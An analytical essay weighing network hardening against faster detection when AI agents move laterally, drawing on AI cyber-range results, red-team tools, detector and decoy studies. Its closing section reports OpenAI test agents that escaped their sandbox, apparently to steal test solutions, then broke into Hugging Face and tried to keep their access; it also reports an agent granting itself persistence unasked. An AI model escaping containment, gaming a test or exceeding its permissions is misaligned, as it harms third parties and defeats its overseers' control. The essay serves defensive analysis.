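Skyhawk Security (2026), which sells AI-run attack simulations, made a more dramatic claim the month before. It announced that its "AI Red Team" had needed only seconds to take control of a financial company's production AWS organisation, meaning all of its accounts together. The tool, which did not need a frontier model, started from a role with few privileges and used only valid, deliberately granted permissions. Skyhawk says the customer had followed best practice, had cleared the critical findings of a leading security product and had no excess permissions to remove. An ordinary attack graph showed no route from that role to control of the organisation.

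If all of this is accurate, it is a pure case of composition. But Skyhawk was testing its own product on an unnamed customer. Expert Insights' *Agentic AI Red Team Takes Control of AWS in Seconds* (2026) notes that the result has not been independently verified, though it adds that the underlying concern is well recognised. Skyhawk's announcement gives the result and says the general method was to change roles and permissions along the way. It does not list the steps or name the attack-graph tool that missed them, but refers readers to a longer account on the company's website.

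"Taken control" may also mean less than it seems to. Skyhawk Security says its product runs simulations against "a digital model of your live cloud environment". The tool uses a digital twin to avoid disrupting live systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Skyhawk Security integrates AWS Continuum to rank exploitable cloud flaws* (2026). If this test ran the same way, the tool found a path through a copy, and nobody took over a live company. If the copy was accurate, the path should also exist in the live system, but a few seconds of simulation give little idea of how long the real requests would take or which alarms they would set off.

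The attack graph's failure is less surprising than Skyhawk makes it sound. A graph that shows only what each identity can do now leaves out what the identity could do after granting itself more permissions. Some graphs include such changes. The detector that Hu and colleagues built traces them from the configuration alone, without an AI attacker, and it found the two real paths that three other tools had missed. It might have found Skyhawk's too.

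It is also doubtful that the customer had nothing to remove. A role that lets an intruder take over the whole organisation has too much power, even if someone had a good reason for granting each of its permissions. Skyhawk seems to agree, since it advertises that its product eliminates such exposures before a breach.

### Unfinished hardening

People who favour hardening reply that it was unfinished in all these cases. Every boundary that an agent crossed still had a path through it. AISI fixed the misconfiguration after its models found it, so an attacker who tries the same chain today should fail, however long they persist.

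Paths created by composition can also be repaired. Pellow could remove the path by letting the support worker reset every password except those of people who can export customer records, and both employees could still do their jobs. At the financial institution that Shevrin and Margalit studied, changing a single policy usually closed most of the paths to a given target, because many paths shared a step. This weakens the calculation with 20 independent routes. If 15 of the 20 pass through the same step, one repair closes all 15.

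Defenders can also use the same models to look for combinations. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how nine UK government organisations searched their public code with AI for a month in 2026. One team had models join single findings into attack paths. The organisations spent £13,000 on tokens, recorded 407 findings and repaired all the critical weaknesses. The Centre still warns that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", since people had to check each finding and put it through the usual repair process, and both take time.

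The argument from exhaustive search also assumes an attacker who really does try everything, and present agents probably don't. AISI's models had different strengths, and AISI expects that larger token budgets could have produced further results, so at least some of its runs must have stopped short. Against an attacker who tries only part of the list, closing one of two working routes still helps:

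| Routes tried, out of 40 | Chance of success with two working routes | With one | With none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 76% | 50% | 0% |
| 35 | 99% | 87.5% | 0% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The partial repair lowers the chance of success by 11 percentage points for the person who tries five routes and by 26 for an agent that gets halfway through the list. Faster search therefore makes incomplete hardening more valuable at first, but the value then declines and disappears only when the search is complete. It is uncertain how far down the table real attackers have got, but they can move further cheaply when another run costs about £150.

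The reply leaves open how a company would know that it has closed every route. Of the 141 queries at the financial institution, 42 returned no path. Shevrin and Margalit had set the tool to stop at ten steps, and they caution that an empty result does not rule out a longer path. Only after further examination did they conclude that the target in these 42 cases was unreachable within its account. Hu and colleagues expect new AWS services to bring new ways of passing permissions on, which someone will have to add to their templates. A company that has closed 19 routes and finds no more can't easily tell whether a 20th remains, and a single remaining route would leave it with no protection against an exhaustive attacker.

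Hardening also doesn't stay finished in a system that changes thousands of times a day. Hu and colleagues suggest checking every configuration change before it takes effect, which would catch new paths of the kinds the checker is built to detect. AISI devoted specialists, a spare copy of its platform and two weeks to the search, and it plans to repeat it as models change. A company without those resources has to assume that some path is open, and the damage then depends largely on how long an intruder can use that path before anyone notices.

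## The view that faster detection matters more

People who favour detection accept that some path will probably stay open. They expect to notice an intruder looking for it and to cut off the intruder's access before the harm becomes serious.

Exhaustive search makes an agent easier to detect because it produces many failures. Suppose that one of 40 routes works, that an agent tries them in random order, and that each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that gets the agent cut off at once. The agent then reaches the working route about 44 per cent of the time, compared with every time if there were no alarms. If the chance is 10 per cent per failure, it succeeds about a quarter of the time. The company doesn't need to find the open route, which was the hardest part of hardening. But it does need working alarms and an immediate response, and the basic monitoring product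 in AISI's exercise raised no alarm.

Harm also tends to grow the longer an intrusion lasts. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report by Google's incident investigators, describes a company that suffered two intrusions. Both began when someone installed a program with a hidden backdoor, and the group that spread it passed the access on to other criminals. The first criminals moved laterally, stole a large volume of customer data and deployed ransomware. While the company was still recovering, a second group got in, moved laterally and created new accounts. The security team removed it within two hours, with little effect on the business. The comparison is imperfect because the groups differed, and few teams can stay as watchful all year as they are during an emergency.

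### What logs can reveal

Detection starts with records such as sign-in logs, which list which account logged in to which machine and when. A cloud provider can also log each request to its interface, including which identity made it and whether the provider allowed it. If the customer has turned logging on, an intruder who moves through the cloud leaves many entries.

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules, such as raising an alarm after ten failed logins in a minute. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) explains that such rules work poorly against lateral movement because intruders can move in many ways, often with the same tools administrators use to maintain machines remotely. Rules that cover all these methods also flag the administrators.

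Anomaly detection instead learns normal behavior during a training period and flags departures from it. Pellow's order service reads the customer database thousands of times a day, but the web server has not needed to open the configuration folder since the migration ended two years ago. A detector could flag the server's first request to open that folder, even though the server has valid permission.

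This is also the main reply to the objection that stolen credentials look legitimate. According to CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, and abuse of valid accounts made up 35 per cent of cloud incidents. A check on identity alone will let through an intruder who uses a valid account. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam, who argues that defenders have an advantage because they know what each user has done before and what the business needs. For example, an intruder with the finance manager's credential may not know that the manager exports customer records only at the end of the quarter. But an intruder who exported them at the usual time, from the manager's own computer, would be very hard to distinguish from the manager.

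Graph-based detectors apply the same idea to connections. In a detector's graph, each node is a machine and each edge is a connection that took place between two machines, whereas an attack graph shows the steps an intruder could take. A model learns which machines usually connect and scores each new edge by how unusual it is. Some detectors merge the whole training period into one graph. Others make a separate graph for each hour or day, or keep the exact time of every connection. Merging loses information about timing, such as whether a familiar connection happened at an unfamiliar hour. Keeping more detail takes more computation and, as Larroche notes, can add noise that causes false alarms.

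### One event in half a million

False alarms are a serious problem because lateral movement is so rare. In 2015 the Los Alamos National Laboratory released 58 days of logs from a real network of about 16,000 machines, recorded while a red team carried out a simulated intrusion. The part that Larroche uses for testing contains 369,569,626 events, of which 702, or about one in 526,000, are labelled malicious.

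On these data, a detector that caught 90 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would catch 632 malicious events and raise about 369,600 false alarms. Only one alarm in 586 would be real. Over the eight weeks of testing, there would be about 6,600 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take 68 analysts working eight-hour days. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 1.7 harmless events in a million.

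Larroche tested three widely cited detectors on the data. The best two gave a malicious event a higher score than a harmless one about 98 per cent of the time. But their average precision (the share of alarms that are real, averaged over stricter and looser settings) was at most 0.09 per cent. The original paper on the best detector reported 32 per cent. Larroche attributes such gaps mainly to researchers discarding harmless events before testing. One group dropped a random selection of users whom the red team never compromised, which a real defender can't do without already knowing who is compromised. On a second dataset, from a simulated company network, all three detectors were about as good as guessing at identifying lateral movement.

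Newer detectors may do better. *CyberGFM* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved the precision of its detector, which borrows its training method from language models, by as much as 580 per cent. A gain of that size would raise Larroche's 0.09 per cent only to about 0.6 per cent, so the benefit depends heavily on the starting precision.

A better reply is that defenders don't have to catch every event. All 702 malicious events belonged to one intrusion, and almost all came from a single machine. As Larroche points out, an analyst who investigates a few can uncover the rest. Average precision is a poor measure of how quickly an analyst would find the intrusion. A detector that ranked one malicious event second in the entire list and the others near the bottom would score only about 0.07 per cent, yet an analyst who started at the top would find the intruder on the second alarm. We can't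 tell from Larroche's measures whether any of the three detectors came close to that.

### From an alarm to a recommendation

Someone still has to decide whether an alarm is real and what to do about it. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) automates most of that work. The system first looks for any machine that makes more than 25 logins within ten seconds. A neural network then compresses the part of the login graph within two connections of that machine into 64 numbers. Next, a program trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct verdicts chooses what to check, such as the machine's own records or the firewall. It must gather evidence from at least two places before it gives a verdict. A language model only explains the result to the analyst, because the researchers don't trust one to keep track of thousands of machines or to choose the response.

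The median time from the first sign of trouble to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.3 seconds, not counting the time the analyst needs to decide. Encoding the graph and choosing an action took less than a tenth of a second, and the language model's explanation took 3.8 seconds. The system spent most of the remaining time waiting for enough logins to arrive, since the test stream supplied ten events a second.

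Vallabhaneni and colleagues also report that 91 per cent of the system's positive verdicts on the Los Alamos data were correct and that it found 87 per cent of the malicious events. These figures are hard to accept. The researchers say they tested on the last eight of the 58 days, but according to Larroche the red team stopped on day 30, so those days should contain no malicious events. The researchers also compare their system with the originally published scores of other detectors, two of which did much worse in Larroche's tests. The timing result is more useful. Investigation need not take long after an alarm, although the accuracy of the verdict remains uncertain.

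### Decoy credentials

Decoys avoid much of the false-alarm problem because nobody has an honest reason to use them. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four kinds of decoy data, which security researchers call honeytokens: fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. Pellow's configuration folder could include a credential that opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. That alarm would be much stronger evidence of an attack than an unusual login, no matter how many millions of ordinary logins took place that day.

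In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against AI agents in a small laboratory system holding made-up records. In the first trial, a debugging page leaked a real key to the records, and decoys lay elsewhere in the system. In both sessions, the agent ignored the decoys, read the real key and exported the records after six requests. An intruder who already has a working route has no reason to look elsewhere.

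Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a smaller model, 20 in each of three versions of the system. The agent exported the records in every session with the leak in place and in none with the leak removed. In the third version, a decoy key replaced the leaked one, and using it cut the agent off for 15 minutes. The agent was cut off in 19 of those 20 sessions and never got the records.

Ghifiardi concludes that all the prevention came from closing the weakness and that the decoy added only detection. That is true of this experiment, but the system had only one planted weakness, so closing it left nothing for detection to prevent. The experiment doesn't test the case that concerns people who favour detection, in which a second route is still open and cutting the agent off after it falls for the decoy could protect the records. It also used models far weaker than the best ones available to attackers.

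In a further trial, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but instead used a decoy key it found on the debugging page, and lost its access. As companies give more routine work to agents, they can rely less on the assumption that honest users never touch a decoy.

Other defenders use decoys to divert attackers. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a router identifies an attacking client and sends all its later requests to an isolated copy of the application. In one set of experiments, every confirmed exploit hit the copy and none compromised a real target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre plans to gather evidence on a much larger scale, using 200,000 simple decoys in cloud environments and two million honeytokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The article adds that attackers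 may become less confident when they know a company uses decoys, though 90 per cent of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use them.

### Cutting off the intruder

To contain an intruder, a defender can revoke the session so that the system stops accepting its credential, disable the account, or isolate any machine the intruder controls from the network. Software can do any of these without waiting for a person. In a test on Google's cloud, Ghifiardi gave the attacker a valid credential and let it log in to a decoy. The system refused the attacker's next request for the records within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. ReliaQuest's *threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* reports containment times of under 4 minutes with automation and up to 16 hours by hand, though ReliaQuest sells security automation.

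An automatic response could disrupt the business. If the hypothetical detector on the Los Alamos network isolated a machine at every alarm, it would wrongly isolate machines 6,600 times a day. Human responders can also do a great deal of damage, even when they know an attack is under way. Mandiant reports that ransomware intruders move so fast that defenders often disconnect their own identity provider, the service that handles everyone's logins, and cause a "self-inflicted business outage" to prevent something worse.

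The usual reply is to keep automatic actions narrow and easy to reverse. In Ghifiardi's cloud test, a legitimate client completed all 100 requests after the attacker had lost access. Vallabhaneni and colleagues let their system take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, but require a person's approval before it disconnects a machine. The system also tests measures on a simulated copy of the network first, to catch harmful side effects such as isolating the only server that translates web names into addresses.

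Narrow responses have drawbacks too. When several agents attacked Ghifiardi's system under separate identities, cutting off one left the others working. The intruder in the AWS case that Elastic reconstructed used eight identities, so revoking the first one that looked suspicious would have left seven. If cut-offs are automatic, an attacker could also lock out an honest user by forging an alert. Ghifiardi's system guarded against this by rejecting forged and repeated alerts.

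### How much time defenders have

Companies that sell detection often support this view with figures on the speed of attacks, but the best-known figures measure different intervals. CrowdStrike publishes breakout times for intrusions by criminals. Mandiant publishes dwell time, the number of days an attacker is present before anyone detects them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) also reports the time one criminal group takes to hand its access to another.

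| Measure | Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | A criminal intruder gains access | The intruder moves to another system | 29 minutes on average; 27 seconds at the fastest |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | One group gains access | A second group has access | 22 seconds (median) |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | The attacker gets in | Someone detects the attacker | 14 days (median) |

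Average breakout time has fallen steadily, according to Palmer. It was 84 minutes in 2022 and 48 in 2024. The average leaves out any intruder whom segmentation stopped at the first machine, because an intrusion that never spreads has no breakout time. It also doesn't measure how soon the harm begins. In one intrusion that CrowdStrike investigated, data theft started within four minutes of first access.

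The median hand-off time of 22 seconds is less alarming than it sounds. In 2022 the median was over eight hours, because the first group usually had to find a buyer for its access. Mandiant explains that many groups now work together directly, and the first installs the second's tools during the initial infection. The shorter time mostly reflects this change in how criminals do business. The second group may not use its access immediately, and in one case from 2025 it started work about 45 minutes after the first group had installed its tool. Defenders can use that interval if they treat a seemingly minor infection as urgent.

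Dwell time depends on the defenders as well as the attacker. The median was 9 days when a company found the intruder itself and 25 days when an outsider told it. These figures cover incidents that Mandiant investigated, so they presumably leave out many intrusions that companies stopped themselves within minutes. Even so, 9 days is so much longer than 29 minutes that many companies could greatly improve their detection and still be too late to stop the first lateral movement.

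None of these figures measures attacks by AI. CrowdStrike links the faster breakouts to AI, but its average covers criminal intrusions in general. Mandiant found attackers using AI for research, deception and writing malware, but does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". The figures therefore show how fast attackers already were with limited help from AI.

### Intruders who slow down

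An attacker who knows that speed sets off alarms can move slowly. Mandiant found a median dwell time of 122 days for espionage, and its Executive Edition reports an average of 393 days for intrusions that used one particularly stealthy backdoor. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder, the logs showing how the intruder got in are gone.

An agent may not have to slow down much to avoid detection. The first filter in SENTINEL-RL reacts to more than 25 logins in ten seconds. An agent that made two attempts a second would stay below that limit and still try all 40 routes in 20 seconds. A lower limit would catch it, but would also flag more of the harmless programs that log in to many machines at once. Models that score each connection by how unusual it is depend less on speed, but they also produce false alarms.

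Slowing down is risky for the attacker, because credentials expire and the company may find and close the route in the meantime. But an agent loses little by waiting, since it can work on other targets between attempts. At one attempt a day, it would try all 40 routes in 40 days, well within the 122-day median time that spies in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed.

Decoys are the best defence against such patience because they work however fast or slowly the intruder moves. Suppose Pellow adds one decoy route that an intruder can't tell from the others, and that anyone who tries it loses all access. An agent that tries the routes in random order has an even chance of reaching the decoy before the route that works. With nine decoys, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of being caught before it finds that route, whether its search takes 20 seconds or six weeks.

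## Can AI attackers cross internal boundaries in tests?

In the 40-route example, each attempt works or fails in a single step, but crossing a divided network takes many successive steps, and a failure at any of them can end the attack. If the steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time completes a chain of 32 only about 3 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent per step, it succeeds 27 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent, a little over half the time. The danger from AI agents therefore depends on whether they have become this reliable at each step. Researchers test them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for trying out attacks and defences.

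### Thirty-two steps across four subnets

AISI's test range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets (sections of a network with their own blocks of addresses), according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though an earlier paper estimated 14. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range tests movement inside it, not breaking in.

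That earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens per run, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those 22 account for only about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work.

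The first complete run came in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The difference between 3 and 6 could be luck, since two equally good versions given ten attempts each would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a better sign of progress because no model had completed it before.

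Larger token budgets help because an agent uses tokens whenever it acts, reads a machine's response or retries after a failure. In AISI's tests, each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of completed steps. Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. The operator needs more money but no extra skill to get this improvement, and a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. A network that stops an agent at 10 million tokens may therefore only have slowed it down.

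But buying more tokens soon gets expensive. If the trend for Opus 4.6 continued, the remaining 16 steps would take nearly 400 times the budget, or more than $30,000 per run. The true figure could be quite different, since the later steps seem to be harder. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in some runs without exceeding 100 million tokens, so a better model did what would have required a far larger budget with an older one.

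An attacker also needs a model they can use for hacking without being blocked. Companies can monitor how people use their closed models and ban those who misuse them, but they lose that control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got about as far as the closed model Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 per run. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, though it doesn't predict that they will match the closed models' recent jumps as quickly.

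The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects. AISI's experts arranged its flaws into a chain, which guaranteed a route across the four subnets. The network had no defenders, and an agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that agents can now follow a long route through a divided network, but they don't show whether a carefully divided network would contain one.

### Where earlier agents got stuck

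An agent can also fail through poor judgement, regardless of the boundaries. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two existing AI tools on the network of a large cyber defence exercise. The network had 46 machines and network devices, divided into four compartments for outward-facing servers, the internal network, ordinary users' computers and administrators' computers. Each tool ran three times using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. Both could map the network, but neither reached lateral movement.

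One tool, Cochise, specialises in attacks on several machines but never broke into any. It dismissed a possible attack without trying it because a version number didn't match. The other, a general coding agent called OpenHands, broke into a machine in every run but lost its connection a total of eight times. Each time, it broke in again and continued exploring without first stabilising the connection. It also looked for further targets in only one subnet. Tung and colleagues conclude that the tools kept track of what they had learned but made choices a skilled person would have avoided.

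Neither tool got far enough to test the boundaries between the four compartments, so these failures are not evidence that the compartments worked. Infrastructure problems also ended every run after 2 to 5.5 hours.

Tung and colleagues designed their own system, AEGIS, to avoid such mistakes by giving it full access to the network in advance. It lists the software on every machine, tests possible attacks one at a time and adds those that work to an attack graph. It then searches the graph for a complete path by carrying out the steps for real. Participants in the exercise found the resulting scenarios comparable to ones written by human experts in learning, engagement, believability and challenge, but these measures assess the quality of the training rather than an intruder's chance of success. An outsider would lack the access AEGIS had, so the system is more useful to an organisation looking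 for attack paths in its own network than to an attacker.

In *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), agents moved laterally, but mostly when a person had planned the attack. The test network ran Active Directory and had segmented subnets. The agents started on a compromised machine and had to read a protected file elsewhere. One scenario had nine tasks, and a harder one had ten and required several moves between machines.

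With an expert's plan, three of the five models completed all nine tasks of the simpler scenario, in 17 to 33 minutes. No model completed more than six of the ten tasks in the harder one. These were each model's best runs, so a typical attempt would have gone worse. The agents often had trouble with individual commands, and one needed nine attempts to complete a single task.

Results without an expert's plan are harder to interpret because the agents wrote their own task lists. Working alone on the simpler scenario, Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks but failed to obtain an administrator's credential or reach the target.

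In one run, however, Opus 4.5 completed 19 of the 20 tasks in its own plan, failing only to get the administrator's credential. Its planned route to the protected file depended on that credential, but it found another way to reach it. Blocking only the planned route would therefore not have protected the file.

The token budgets were also much smaller than AISI's. No autonomous run used more than 1.25 million tokens, an eightieth of what AISI allowed on The Last Ones. Some of the agents might have succeeded with a larger budget.

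In earlier research, models' difficulty with individual commands led Singer and colleagues to build Incalmo, a system that turns a model's general intentions into working commands. They also built MHBench, a benchmark for attacks across several machines. Mamun and colleagues object that a system like Incalmo hides the errors that most often stop an agent when it works alone. Tung and colleagues add that Incalmo can use only actions that people have selected for it. This work is now mainly of historical interest, because the best models no longer need as much help with their tools.

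### A link between two cloud networks

None of these tests used a cloud system. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an AI attacker called Zealot to test one. A supervising agent plans the attack and directs three specialist agents, one to map networks, one to look for flaws in web applications and one to work with cloud identities. The supervisor records everything they find but gives each specialist only its next instruction. Unit 42 chose this design after agents without central control repeated or obstructed one another's work.

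The team placed Zealot on a machine in an isolated Google Cloud environment and told it to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets, without telling it how. The first identity it captured could do little. But the private network it started in had a peering link to a second private network, so machines in one could contact machines in the other. Zealot found the link and then a flawed web application in the second network, from which it obtained a credential for an identity with much broader permissions.

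Google's cloud denied this identity access when it tried to read the data. Zealot then used the identity's other permissions to copy the data out. As with Pellow's support worker, the problem is how permissions combine.

The sandbox had two separate networks, but the link between them let Zealot reach the machine it needed. In CISA's terms, the sandbox had macrosegmentation without effective microsegmentation. If only a few named machines had been able to use the link, Zealot might never have reached the application. If the application's identity had held only the permissions it needed, Zealot could have done much less after reaching it. Zealot's success is therefore evidence against loosely controlled links between segments, but hardly any evidence against segmentation itself.

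Zealot's agents also sometimes got into loops that a person had to end. The mapping agent would pick an address that looked interesting and examine it at length, although a human observer could see at once that it was irrelevant. At other times Zealot did more than Unit 42 had asked, such as giving itself a way to return to a machine it had taken over. Without human help, the attack might still have succeeded, or it might have used up its budget on the wrong address. Unit 42 describes a successful attack but gives no success rate to help us judge which was more likely.

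The main limit on the conclusion is that Unit 42 planted the flaws. The team says that flaws like these exist in most clouds, but an attack needs several of them in the right places. If an attack needed four flaws, and each were present in 70 per cent of clouds independently of the others, only 24 per cent of clouds would have all four, and even those might not form a path. The test shows that an agent can find and use such a path, which is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't measure how many companies have one.

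### A hardened network with no planted route

In April, AISI said it would build ranges with stronger defences, including active monitoring and people or systems that respond during an attack. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes Zero Energy, its hardest range to date. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it, but it still has nobody responding to attacks.

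The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI built it with SpecterOps, which sells BloodHound, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture. The corporate network, management and research each have a separate Active Directory forest, which is a group of accounts and machines with its own administrators. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines.

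The models received network access but no login credentials. They had to gain administrator control of the research systems, without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs, and Zorz gives the typical times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
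| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The change from failing every attempt to succeeding every time probably exaggerates how much the models improved, because a modest gain in reliability at each step can decide whether a long attack succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a smaller change on a separate test of complete attacks, where the average success rate rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. That is still a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out only months earlier, in July.

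The most important finding for hardening is that the Astra models got in by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour in its ranges. It weakens the reassurance that an agent searching exhaustively can try only the steps it already knows. An attack graph made from known techniques can't include a technique that an attacker works out during the attack. The models got in despite the involvement of SpecterOps, which has unusual expertise in finding attack paths.

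However, an error in the range's router makes the result less clear. It let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines, so their success isn't evidence that they could have crossed that part of the network segmentation. The evidence that models can cross identity boundaries is stronger, because every run began without a credential and every completed run by the two Astra models ended with administrator control of the research systems.

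The test network also lacked some hardening. AISI had to turn off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because the set didn't work well inside the simulation. The machines' patches dated from before September 2026, so they lacked the latest security updates. A fully updated network with all its protections on might have closed some of the routes the models used. But many real companies are also behind on updates, and probably few have had their networks reviewed by a national security agency.

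The result applies to clouds only with more caution, because Zero Energy has no cloud systems or real users, which AISI calls unusual today. It is also smaller than most company networks, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The five-step path that models found in AISI's own cloud is more direct evidence that agents can cross cloud boundaries along a route nobody planted, though they started with an ordinary researcher's access.

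AISI also tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with hacking. OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users and monitors what they do, so an ordinary criminal with a public account should find it harder to repeat the attack. This protection depends on OpenAI, and companies can't count on it once an open-weight model becomes equally capable.

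The range had no defenders, which may matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median was almost three times as long. A security team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour would have had plenty of time to stop it. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes ranges in which an attacking AI and a defending AI operate at the same time. The company, which sells AI security tools, argues that static ranges "severely underestimate real-world risk". For lateral movement, they seem at least as likely to overestimate it, because an agent in an undefended range can act conspicuously without being stopped.

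### The missing comparison

None of these tests varies the segmentation or permissions while keeping the attacker the same. Comparing The Last Ones with Zero Energy doesn't isolate their effect, because the two ranges differ in layout, protections and goals, as well as in whether someone planted a route. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. It plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. That should help measure how much protection the outer boundary provides, but the internal boundaries would stay the same.

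Ghifiardi's very small laboratory trial ran the same agent against the system with and without the leaked key. The agent failed without the key, but this was expected because the leak was the only planted weakness. Closing the peering link in Zealot's sandbox would also be a weak test if no other route existed. Unit 42 says that blocking any single step in the attack chain stalls the whole operation. That is true if the attacker has only one chain to follow, but in the Windows study an agent failed to get the administrator's credential and still reached the file.

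An informative experiment would need networks in which nobody knows how many routes exist. Researchers could copy the configurations of several real companies, remove the data and make four versions of each copy. One version would keep the existing rules and permissions, one would only add strict segmentation, one would only narrow the permissions, and one would do both. The same model would attack every version with the same instructions, starting points, target and token budget. Any consistent difference in its success between versions of the same network would come from the boundaries.

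Researchers would need more runs than the tests so far have used. To tell a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 30 per cent with the usual statistical confidence, they would need about 42 runs of each version, or 168 in total. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, these would cost about $28,000. Failed runs could cost more, because an agent that doesn't reach its target may use its whole budget. Large differences between companies would also require more runs. Even so, the tokens would probably cost little compared with building the networks, since AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy.

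The researchers should record how many identities the agent compromised and how many tokens it used, as well as whether it reached the target. If it compromised 30 identities in the original network and 3 in the segmented one, segmentation greatly reduced the blast radius, even if the agent got the data both times. Token use would show how much work each boundary added. The researchers could also test a network where the company had closed only half of the known routes, since most real hardening is unfinished.

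Repeating everything with budgets of 10 million and 100 million tokens would help to show whether hardening stops the agent or only slows it down. Suppose that with the smaller budget the agent succeeds in 60 per cent of runs on the original network and 20 per cent on the hardened one. If the larger budget raises these rates to 90 and 85 per cent, the hardening mostly made the attack slower and more expensive, as people who stress exhaustive search would expect. If success rises to 90 per cent on the original network but stays near 20 per cent on the hardened one, the boundaries are stopping the agent, and hardening has become more valuable as attackers have become more persistent.

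## Which boundaries failed and which held in real intrusions

AISI's ranges had no defenders, but Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, had a security team and live monitoring when AI agents broke into its production systems in July 2026. The intrusion is unusually well documented because Hugging Face and the company whose agents broke in both published detailed accounts.

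### Five days in July

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off their usual safeguards. They escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a supporting service. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents inferred Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and set out to steal them.

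Hugging Face describes an intrusion by a single agent. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the incident without payment from OpenAI, puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation that used only public information, puts it at 700. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents shared findings on an improvised message board, so many agents could soon use a credential that one had found.

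Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline it published on 27 July, covers about 17,600 recovered actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Day | Actions | How far the agents got |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Took over an outside system as a base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Gathered information |
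| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Took control of machines inside Hugging Face, read an internal database and gained administrator access to other clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Explored the internal network and reached source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Tried to keep their access until Hugging Face cut them off |

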